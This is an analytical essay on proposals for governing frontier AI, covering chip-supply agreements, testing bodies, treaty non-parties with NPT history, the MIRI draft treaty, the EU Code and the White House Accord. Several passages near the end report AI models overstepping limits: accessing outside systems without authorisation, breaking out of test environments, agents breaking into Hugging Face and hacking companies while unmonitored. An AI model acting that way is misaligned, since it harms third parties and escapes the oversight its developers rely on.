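Belfield would introduce the agreement in stages. Companies would first record advanced chips in a registry, which could start with reports from only six firms, including Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Supplier audits would come next, followed by chips with built-in security features such as location checks. Participating countries would withhold chips from non-participants only in the final stage. Belfield thinks building these institutions may take years or decades.

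Withholding chips could work because they go out of date quickly, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier for long. Few countries would need to take part, since the critical suppliers are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Ordinary buyers of electronics would hardly notice, because fewer than one in 400,000 chips are of this kind. But the scheme assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computation, and Belfield acknowledges that withholding chips would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced that need.

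A country that lost access could regain it by coming into compliance. Belfield presents this as an improvement for China, which existing export controls cut off without offering a way back. But he thinks the agency is more likely to consist of US allies without China. In that case, China could be found compliant only if the agency assessed countries it had not admitted.

### Testing the model

Demis Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States establish a standards body to test frontier models. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he published the essay in July 2026 and became its chair three weeks later, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). He based the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by industry and oversees American brokers under federal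 supervision.

The standards body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Models below the thresholds would be exempt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would skip the voluntary stage and give a federal agency the power to block releases from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

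Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that the rules would apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed. Hassabis himself wrote only that the framework "could" apply to them. His caution is sensible, because an American body cannot simply demand an unreleased model from a developer in France and can only threaten to keep the finished product off the American market. Such a ban would do little to a developer that has no American customers or uses its model only internally.

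In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and recommend reserving seats for them. They also recommend that the body certify processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model soon becomes outdated. That change would bring the proposal closer to company-level regulation.

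In July, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that the White House was reviewing a plan similar to the proposal. By December, a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The administration instead chose the White House Accord, a single page that relies on what Trump called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Accord covers companies that sign it, regardless of what their models can do.

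### Three test cases

The table shows how each of these proposals would classify three hypothetical developers and who would bear the consequences. "Certified" here means that the relevant international body has approved the country's regulation of AI.

| Proposal | Careful company in an uncertified country | Careless company in a certified country | Open-weight model whose copies have spread |
|---|---|---|---|
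| Company spending test | Inside if it spends enough and the law reaches it; pays for compliance | Inside if it spends enough; pays for its own failures | Developer may be inside; copy holders are outside, and their potential victims bear the risk |
| Country certification | Outside; the company and its customers lose trade | Inside; other local companies also pay if the country loses its certificate | Developer is inside if its country is; trade bans miss copy holders who sell nothing |
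| Secure Chips Agreement | Outside; all large chip buyers in the country lose supplies | Inside; loses chips if its own government acts | Developer is inside if its country is; copy holders need few chips, and the public bears the risk |
| US standards body | Inside if its model passes; pays for testing | Inside if its model passes; the public bears the risk of theft | Developer may lose the American market; law-abiding users lose the model and criminals keep it |

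The careful company does worst under the two country-level proposals. The import ban in Trager and colleagues' scheme would also affect its customers. A carmaker in a certified country that used the company's model to design parts might have to switch models before it could export its cars. The company could avoid the ban by moving its training abroad, because the ban depends on where a model was trained. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, it might rent chips in a compliant country, since Belfield's domestic rules require cloud providers to report large foreign jobs but do not ban them outright. Both workarounds would encourage careful companies to leave, and the country would lose some of the people with the strongest reason to demand a competent regulator.

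Hassabis's proposal is more lenient toward this company, but would require it to give an unreleased model to a body that answers to the US government. Some governments might forbid that. A spending test in American law would apply regardless of the home country's certification, but it would probably not cover a company with no business in the United States.

The country-level proposals have the opposite problem with the careless company. The company can trade and buy chips under its country's certificate until the national regulator acts, for example by revoking its licence. Belfield adds that a government could stop such a company from accumulating chips. If the regulator does nothing, the international body can only act against the whole country, which would hurt careful developers there too. The body would probably hesitate to cut off a large economy because of one company, and the company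 would know this.

A model test could also let the careless company through, because its model might pass every test while its security was too poor to stop a thief from copying the weights. Hassabis would encourage Frontier Labs to maintain strong cybersecurity and vet key staff, but the eventual legal requirement in his essay is that the model pass. A spending test handles this case best because it lets regulators examine how the company operates, but the sample statute would not cover a careless company that spent $900 million a year.

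None of the four proposals works for an open-weight model once copies have spread. None assigns a legal status to someone who merely downloads a model, so the rules have to apply to the developer before release. Trager and colleagues' licensing rules would require developers to prevent unauthorised copying and some kinds of fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights. Belfield would eventually let national regulators decide whether a company could deploy a high-risk model. Hassabis's test could also set strict requirements for open models, but a developer abroad might publish anyway, and an American hospital would then have to stop using the model while a criminal group could continue.

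This case could soon become the most important of the three. Hassabis told Axios in July that within 18 months, or by about January 2028, open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's dangerous cyber capabilities and worse. He added that the big laboratories' own future models would also be dangerous.

### Whether country status is fair

Country-level status penalizes a careful company for its government's failures. It may also be unfair to the countries. Belfield expects critics to say that the Secure Chips Agreement, like the NPT, sets up an "unfair divide" between states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might resent losing supplies because they lacked an effective regulator.

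The comparison with the NPT is a little harsh. That treaty limited its privileged class to countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before a set date, whereas a country could become compliant under Belfield's agreement at any time. But a regulator costs money and needs scarce experts, and the countries that wrote the standards would find them the easiest to meet. Trager and colleagues' proposal for monitoring companies on a country's behalf would help with the expense, but not for a company whose government refused to ask for it.

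Supporters of country-level status can reply that only states can compel inspection. A company may invite an auditor in and later withdraw the invitation, or show the auditor one data centre and not disclose another. A state can threaten the company with fines, a search warrant or the loss of its licence. International bodies, including the IAEA, have no such powers of their own. Trager and colleagues therefore leave legal penalties to the home state even where international staff do the monitoring.

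This reply is right that inspection needs a state to enforce it, but that state does not have to be the company's home. A country with a large market can make inspection a condition of sale, as the United States does when it refuses drugs from foreign factories that turn its inspectors away. Hassabis's proposal would use the same kind of pressure. Such pressure works only on developers that want to sell in that country, and inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter a data centre.

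A fairer system might allow a company in an uncertified country to qualify on its own if its government gave international inspectors legal authority over it. Trager and colleagues consider a similar arrangement in which trading partners would insist on monitoring individual companies. They warn that this would be controversial, because it would extend one country's laws into another, and that it might make national certification less desirable. These drawbacks seem worth accepting when a small country has one good laboratory and no prospect of building a full regulator soon.

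The question may soon become practical. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing" on AI, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to outline his ideas at the group's meeting in Florida this month, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Trager and colleagues also thought a small group might have to begin first and admit others later. If such a coalition restricted trade with non-members from the start, most of the world's developers would be outside it, including many that had done nothing wrong.

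## States and companies that never joined

A non-party is a state that has not joined a treaty and so has not accepted its duties. A non-signatory is a company that has declined to sign a voluntary code or accord, or was never invited to. Both differ from a rule-breaker, which accepted a duty and then failed to meet it. Other governments may reasonably fear a non-party more than a member that files its reports late, but they cannot accuse it of a breach, so they have to base their complaint on what it is building or doing.

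A state usually signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, and becomes a party only when it ratifies. Britain signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024 but two years later had not ratified it, so it was still not a party. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state in this position must not defeat the treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it no longer intends to join. This is a much weaker duty than having to file reports or admit inspectors.

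### The rule of consent

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Under Article 35, the outside state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. The members of the NPT therefore cannot oblige India to admit inspectors by agreeing among themselves.

A state that hasn't joined a treaty can still acquire similar duties from other sources. When enough states follow a rule because they believe the law requires it, the rule can become customary law and bind states outside the treaty where it first appeared. The UN Security Council can also impose duties on every UN member. In April 2004 it passed Resolution 1540, which requires all states to control materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to keep them from non-state groups. India, Pakistan and Israel must comply, although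 none belongs to the NPT. The Council could pass a similar resolution on AI, but any of its five permanent members could veto it, and the United States currently opposes global regulation of AI.

The rule of consent allows members to treat outsiders less favorably than they treat each other. For example, the export restrictions in Article III of the NPT apply whether or not the buyer has joined the treaty. They bind the seller, so the buyer can still refuse inspection and go without the fuel.

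### The NPT's cut-off date

Article IX.3 of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. That cutoff has passed, so no other country can ever qualify. France and China stayed out of the treaty for more than two decades, but they could keep their weapons when they joined in 1992 because France had first tested in 1960 and China in 1964. India first tested in 1974. It called the device a "peaceful nuclear explosive", according to Robichaud's history in Asterisk, but the name didn't affect India's status because the definition covers any nuclear explosive device. Pakistan first tested in 1998, and Israel has never acknowledged a test.

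India, Pakistan and Israel could therefore join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean giving up their weapons and accepting safeguards on all their nuclear material. South Africa took this route in 1991 after dismantling its six bombs. The alternative is to amend the treaty, but Article VIII requires the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five recognised weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board. Even then, the amendment would apply only to the parties that ratified it.

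India objects that the treaty is discriminatory, because it lets five countries keep their weapons and forbids everyone else to have any. The objection has some force, since the United States and the Soviet Union led the negotiations and the cut-off date protected both. The objection also suited an Indian government that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb.

A country's refusal to join a treaty does not reliably predict what it will do later. Asterisk lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among the early holdouts from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some of them had active weapons programmes. Three of the six have since joined and have no nuclear weapons.

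### Israel's silence

Israel has the same legal standing as India and Pakistan, but its government neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Robichaud dates its first bomb to 1967. Israeli leaders have said since the 1960s that their country will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Yitzhak Rabin, then ambassador in Washington, told American officials that a weapon had not been "introduced" if nobody had tested or announced it. By that definition, Israel could hold a complete arsenal without breaking its promise.

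Israel is clearly a non-party, but because of this silence other governments have to infer what it has. Some of the best public evidence comes from Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who took photographs inside the Dimona nuclear complex and gave them to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. The IAEA inspects a small research reactor at Soreq under a separate agreement, but does not inspect Dimona. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash near the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear explosion, and experts still disagree about its cause. Proof that Israel was responsible would settle whether it had the capability, but Israel still would not qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, because the explosion would have come more than twelve years after the Article IX.3 cutoff.

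Supporters of the policy argue that an open declaration would pressure Israel's neighbours to build their own weapons. Egypt and other Arab states see a double standard, since they accepted inspection of their facilities while Israel's main one stays closed. Both arguments are reasonable, and they explain why the silence has lasted. The silence spares Israel's allies from choosing between openly accepting another nuclear-armed state and punishing it.

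An AI developer could adopt the same policy by keeping its best model in-house and declining to discuss what the model can do. An outsider could easily tell that the developer had signed nothing, but would struggle to estimate the model's capability. That estimate would probably be less reliable than estimates of Israel's nuclear capability, because a data centre used for dangerous research looks much like any other, whereas Israel has a recognisable reactor at Dimona.

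### The exception for India

Staying out of the NPT hurt India mainly through lost trade. After its 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for nuclear exports. From 1992 the guidelines required most buyers, apart from the five recognised weapon states, to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India could not do this without opening its weapons programme to inspectors. It therefore had trouble buying reactors and fuel, and by 2008 a uranium shortage was keeping its nuclear power stations well below capacity.

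President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to end this isolation in a joint statement on 18 July 2005. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and other suppliers to change their guidelines. In return, Singh promised to separate India's civilian and military nuclear plants and put the civilian ones under safeguards. India would also continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests, support talks on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs, and not sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it.

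The separation plan followed in March 2006. India would open 14 of its 22 power reactors, including those under construction, to inspectors by 2014. Foreign suppliers had already required safeguards on six of the 14, so the plan added eight. India kept inspectors out of the remaining eight power reactors, its fast breeder reactors (which can produce more plutonium than they consume), the reactors that make plutonium for weapons, the military enrichment and reprocessing plants, and its existing plutonium. It also kept the right to decide whether each future reactor would be civilian.

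Congress passed the necessary law in December 2006, and the IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement with India on 1 August 2008. The 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group then had to agree by consensus. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that held out for conditions, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested again. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly restated India's moratorium on nuclear tests, and the group approved the waiver the next day. The waiver allowed exports to Indian civilian facilities under nuclear safeguards. A test would not automatically end trade, but members could meet to discuss a response.

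The waiver changed the suppliers' guidelines but not the treaty, so India remained a non-party. In practice, however, its position now resembled that of the five recognised weapon states, with inspectors in its civilian plants but not its military ones.

Critics said this rewarded India for staying out. Other countries had given up the right to nuclear weapons in return for a promise of civilian nuclear trade, but India got the trade while keeping its weapons. Imported uranium could also help the weapons programme, because every tonne India bought for its civilian reactors freed a tonne of its own for military use. Many critics wanted the suppliers to insist that India stop producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, as the United States, Russia, Britain and France had.

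The deal's defenders replied that India would not disarm, whatever the suppliers did, and that inspecting some of its reactors was better than inspecting almost none. They also pointed out that India's record on nuclear exports was much better than Pakistan's. A.Q. Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's bomb, had run an illicit network that sold nuclear technology. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal.

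The critics' argument about uranium is more convincing, because inspecting a civilian reactor does not limit the use of domestic uranium elsewhere. Their fear that the deal would tempt members to leave the treaty looks weaker, because no member left in the decade after the waiver. This is only modest evidence, since a country that left would face suspicion and penalties that India avoided by never joining.

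The deal also created a dispute over who else should qualify. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and the United States refused. China then supplied Pakistan with two more power reactors, claiming that an older agreement covered them. In 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China objected that India was not a member of the NPT. The group might have avoided some of this by publishing criteria that any country outside the treaty could try to meet, instead of making an exception for one country.

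A similar agreement on AI would be less useful to inspectors. A country or company that opened only some of its data centres to inspection, as India did with its reactors, could copy a model from an inspected data centre to a closed one in minutes.

### Non-parties in the MIRI draft treaty

The MIRI draft treaty would treat non-parties much more harshly than the NPT does. Article I of MIRI's first published version allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Article VI implements this rule through sales controls.

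| Item for sale | Buyer in a member state | Buyer in a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Depends on the risk that the buyer's country will divert it or leave the treaty | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction | Only if the treaty's agency authorises and tracks the sale |

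The last row could affect far more people than the other two. The draft counts a chip as "advanced" if its maker used a 28-nanometre or newer manufacturing process. That generation dates from around 2011, so the definition covers the main processors of nearly all current phones and laptops. The draft has no exception for chips inside finished products. A non-party with no AI industry could therefore need an international agency's permission to import ordinary electronics.

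Article II presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, and this presumption also covers non-parties. Article XII allows members to act, with force as a last resort, against any state or company, inside or outside the treaty, on credible evidence of activities "aimed at" superintelligence. Because Article II presumes the aim, members would in practice need evidence only of the training.

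In a post defending the scheme, the MIRI Technical Governance Team explains why it considers outsiders so dangerous. Together with the draft, its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.
2. One project is enough to cause this, wherever it takes place.
3. If only some countries stop, the less cautious ones will overtake them.
4. Frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips, and a coalition that controlled the supply could keep them from everyone else.
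5. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce a superintelligence, so any large unsupervised training run might be the fatal one.

From these premises it follows that members should withhold chips from non-parties and treat large unauthorised training runs as attempts to build superintelligence.

Most of the argument depends on the first premise, which the team takes from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many AI researchers think extinction is possible but far from certain. Someone who put the risk at 5% might still support inspections and limits on chip exports, since a 5% chance of everyone dying is enormous. But they would find it much harder to justify presuming that a country is trying to build something catastrophic, when by their own estimate the country would probably end up with an ordinary commercial model.

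The worry that less cautious countries will get ahead is more widely shared. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that non-parties could cause problems without building a superintelligence themselves, for example by taking in researchers who want to escape the rules or hosting secret projects for member states. Their companies could also undercut competitors that pay for compliance. Members would have to spend money monitoring even harmless non-parties, which would discourage small countries from joining early.

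The case for controlling chips is fairly strong at first. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the processors in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the memory. An excluded country would find it extremely hard to replace all these suppliers, and the chips it already had would gradually wear out.

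Chip controls would have less effect on chips a country bought before the treaty. A non-party with 1,000 H100s could complete a training run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The team accepts that countries with very large stocks have to be brought in as members. It also concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing, though it expects this would take many years for a country with few chips. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a hundredfold advantage would last only about four years. But that rate reflects research by well-equipped laboratories, so an isolated country would probably progress more slowly.

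The presumption about superintelligence is the weakest part of the scheme, because it would apply to developers with ordinary commercial aims. If a company in a country that hasn't joined trained a model like DeepSeek-R1 today, using about four times the permitted computation, it would be treated under the draft as trying to build superintelligence, even if it only wanted a better chatbot. The company would also have no obvious way to get permission, since the draft has member states report training runs to the agency and includes no similar arrangement for non-members.

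The nuclear regime is a better model, because the IAEA has long inspected individual facilities in India, Pakistan and Israel under separate agreements. An AI treaty could likewise let a non-party rebut the presumption by inviting inspectors to the data centre. A refusal would then be some evidence of a dangerous project, unlike merely not having joined the treaty.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites North Korea and Iran as precedents for dealing with countries that pursue dangerous technology against international norms. Neither is a good precedent for a country that never joined, because North Korea joined the NPT before leaving it and Iran came under suspicion as a member. India, Pakistan and Israel are closer cases, since they built nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. India and Pakistan faced sanctions after their 1998 tests, but the United States lifted most of them within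 a few years. The nuclear record therefore gives little support for treating non-parties as harshly as the draft does. MIRI would probably reply that the stakes are different, because a note to the draft compares the danger from one superintelligence in a non-party to a mass exchange of thermonuclear weapons.

### Consent and self-defence

A non-party can also object that it never accepted the 10^24 limit and so cannot violate it. Article XII nevertheless refers to states acting "in violation of" the treaty's limits and expressly includes non-parties. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, this wording is a mistake, because the limits bind only the states that accepted them.

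The objection has little force against denying chips to non-parties. A country can stop selling to another without its consent, and the NPT's members already put conditions on nuclear exports to countries outside the treaty. A non-party denied chips might have a claim under a trade agreement, but such agreements usually make exceptions for national security.

Coercion needs another legal basis, and the draft cites self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Self-defence does not depend on consent, since a state may defend itself against an attacker that never signed anything. But Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The usual standard, set out by US Secretary of State Daniel Webster in 1841, is that the need must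 be instant and overwhelming and leave no moment for deliberation. A training run that takes months and may produce nothing dangerous would rarely meet this standard.

MIRI argues that superintelligence could act so quickly and on such a scale that waiting for an attack would be fatal. If MIRI is right about the danger, this is a good reason to change the law of self-defence, but it isn't a convincing reading of the current law. The treaty's members could not change that law alone, because the UN Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty. Under the draft, the parties agree that properly conducted protective actions are not acts of aggression, but Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties means this agreement would not bind the country under attack or any ally outside the treaty.

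The self-defence argument, if valid, would apply equally to a member that was secretly building a superintelligence. Article XII reflects this by covering both parties and non-parties. Any justification for force would therefore have to rest on evidence of a dangerous project, and not having joined the treaty does not add to that evidence.

### Companies and the EU Code of Practice

Companies differ from states because a government can bind them by law without their consent. A company's refusal to sign a voluntary code may therefore change little if a law already requires the same things.

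The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is an example. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with companies and others, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third is for developers whose models the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories in October 2026. The article also explains that the Code is a way to demonstrate compliance with the law and does not replace it.

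Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts would harm innovation and the copyright provisions went too far.

Neither decision released the company from any duty under the Act. A signatory can show that it complies by pointing to the measures in the Code, whereas a company that hasn't signed must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the European Commission then assesses. The Commission has said that such companies may receive more requests for information, because it will know less about how they work. It may also take a signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. Meta therefore has more to explain than Google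 does, and can be less certain that the Commission will accept its explanation.

xAI's position shows why a yes-or-no list of signatories can mislead. The chapter it signed is the one that deals with dangerous capabilities, so for that purpose it is as much a signatory as OpenAI. It has to find its own way to show compliance only on transparency and copyright.

In late August 2026 the Commission sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48. The Commission did not publish their names, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies that did not join the Code are getting closer attention. A request for information does not imply that a company has broken the law.

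### The White House Accord

No comparable federal law backs the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A company should hire an outside auditor, appoint a board committee, monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works.

Sundar Pichai signed the Accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos and AMD's Lisa Su were among those who attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The list of signatories had not grown by 3 December, when officials met them to discuss carrying out the Accord. Reuters names the same companies, except that it lists SpaceX, which now owns xAI, instead of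 xAI.

The table compares company positions on the two documents. The entries for Amazon, Meta and xAI under the EU Code date from the summer of 2025.

| Company | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
| Mistral | Signed | Not a signatory |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter | Signed |
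| Meta | Declined | Signed |

Microsoft's absence from the Accord is weak evidence that it objects to outside scrutiny. Microsoft signed the EU Code, and *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral in signing the Paris call, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. Mistral may be absent from the Accord only because it was not invited to a White House lunch.

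Signing is also weak evidence that a company is safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that three signatories had recently disclosed incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models accessed outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta reported models that reached beyond their test environments. Because these companies disclosed their incidents, their records may look worse than those of companies that said nothing.

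Staying out of the Accord does not change a company's legal rights or duties. State laws such as California's SB 53 apply to developers above their thresholds whether or not they signed. Signing may carry more legal risk than refusing. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and it could use a broken public promise as evidence. Crowell & Moring also warns that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A cautious general counsel could therefore advise against signing for reasons unrelated to safety.

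### Who writes the rules

Critics of voluntary accords often say that the companies that sign them write terms to suit themselves. There is good evidence that one signatory had a large part in writing this one. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had the idea at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and circulated a draft before the White House lunch. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported the story, and Politico's sources later confirmed it, although two of them said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

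The Accord's terms were not demanding. It originally had no penalties or timetable, and many developers already had internal safety teams. Zuckerberg described it to reporters as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. Meta turned down the EU Code, which independent experts had written, and then signed the Accord, which its own chief executive had drafted. This looks self-serving, though a company could object to the EU Code without objecting to safety rules, because the Code includes a copyright chapter and is tied to a law with fines.

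The pledge became more specific after the signing. In December the companies agreed to dates for hiring auditors and setting up controls, so they were willing to accept more than the September text required. They still face no penalty for missing those dates.

Large companies also influenced other American rules in 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August about the undisclosed federal testing framework, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. A small company can hardly prepare for a test that it has not seen but its larger competitors have discussed with the government. In September, Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump about a proposed AI regulator. According to Constantin (2026) in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, industry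 would have run the regulator under both options then being considered.

In Europe, signatories also meet the Commission's AI Office in a taskforce that discusses how to apply the Code, and companies that refused to sign have no seat. But the results have not obviously favoured signatories. After the July 2026 meeting, the AI Office said that evidence of how people use a model could count in assessing its risks, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). It also said that companies could rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses let a company assess a model by how much danger it adds to what other models already pose, so without limits a careless developer outside the Code could lower the standard for everyone else.

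In Europe, a public authority interprets the Code and can overrule the companies. The Accord's signatories, by contrast, plan to develop standards among themselves. Officials attended the December meeting, but no regulator is responsible for approving the standards. The Accord also says it may make sense to turn these measures into law over time. If Congress did so, Microsoft, Amazon and every smaller laboratory would have to follow standards written by their competitors. Publishing the drafts and inviting comments from companies that haven't signed would take little effort and would reduce this problem.

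## Capabilities that the rules do not require anyone to report

A developer can have a dangerous capability and tell no government about it without breaking any rule. Such a "lawful outsider" may have signed every available code and accord, provided that none of the developer's duties covers the capability. For example, a company might file every report that California requires about its public chatbot while running a much stronger model in-house that no inspector has seen.

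A developer may have no duty to report a dangerous capability if it has not released the model, if it falls below a legal threshold, or if the only scheme that would cover the model is voluntary.

### Unreleased models

Developers use new models internally before they sell them, often to write code or run experiments, and the internal versions may have fewer protections than the public ones. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left safeguards off during a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models hacked three companies while running without the monitoring that it uses on public versions. Chan called the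 missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in the recent incidents but did not tie them to a specific one. A model can harm outsiders before its release, so a law that applies only after release applies too late to prevent that harm.

The EU's AI Act covers an unreleased model mainly when the developer intends to put it on the market. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Recital 97 adds that the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. What counts as essential is open to dispute. If a company used an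 unreleased model to write the software behind its chatbot, it could claim that the model was not essential because its programmers might have done the same work, and the Commission could reply that the chatbot depends on the model.

California's SB 53 comes closer to regulating internal use. Developers above both its compute and revenue thresholds must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The state receives only this summary of the company's own work, and the law gives it no right to test the model. Developers have to publish a report on a particular model only when they release it.

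New York's RAISE Act also covers internal use. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but it does not take effect until January 2027.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October that companies be required to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The requirement would cover the internal use that most worries people who expect AI to speed up its own development. A company could do a lot of this work without ever offering the model to customers.

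### Developers below the thresholds

A developer below SB 53's compute threshold does not have to report anything to California, however capable its model is. A laboratory above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold would also not have to send summaries about internal use to the state. If it never released the model, it would have nothing to publish, and its only duty would be to report critical safety incidents.

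SB 53 narrowly defines the incidents that developers must report. They include theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases such a risk. A small laboratory with a dangerous model and good security could therefore comply with the law without the state knowing anything about the model.

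### Voluntary testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed CAISSI, tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had such agreements since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre mainly tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. By May it had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware describes the five companies as all the major American frontier laboratories, although Meta is not among them.

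A company that stopped submitting models to the centre would break no law, and the centre has no permanent basis in statute. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, questions the centre's independence because it relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, though she accepts that its security tests may be rigorous. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, the centre's annual budget is $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, even though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

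The framework under Executive Order 14409 gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a larger role. According to the Federal Register text, confidentiality rules protect the models that developers submit, and developers can help the government choose the "trusted partners" that receive a model before the public does.

Little else is public. In August, the White House would not disclose who had seen the finished framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The administration had still not published it by 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). De Mooy adds that about 100 organisations had early access to models by August, but the government had published no criteria for choosing those organisations.

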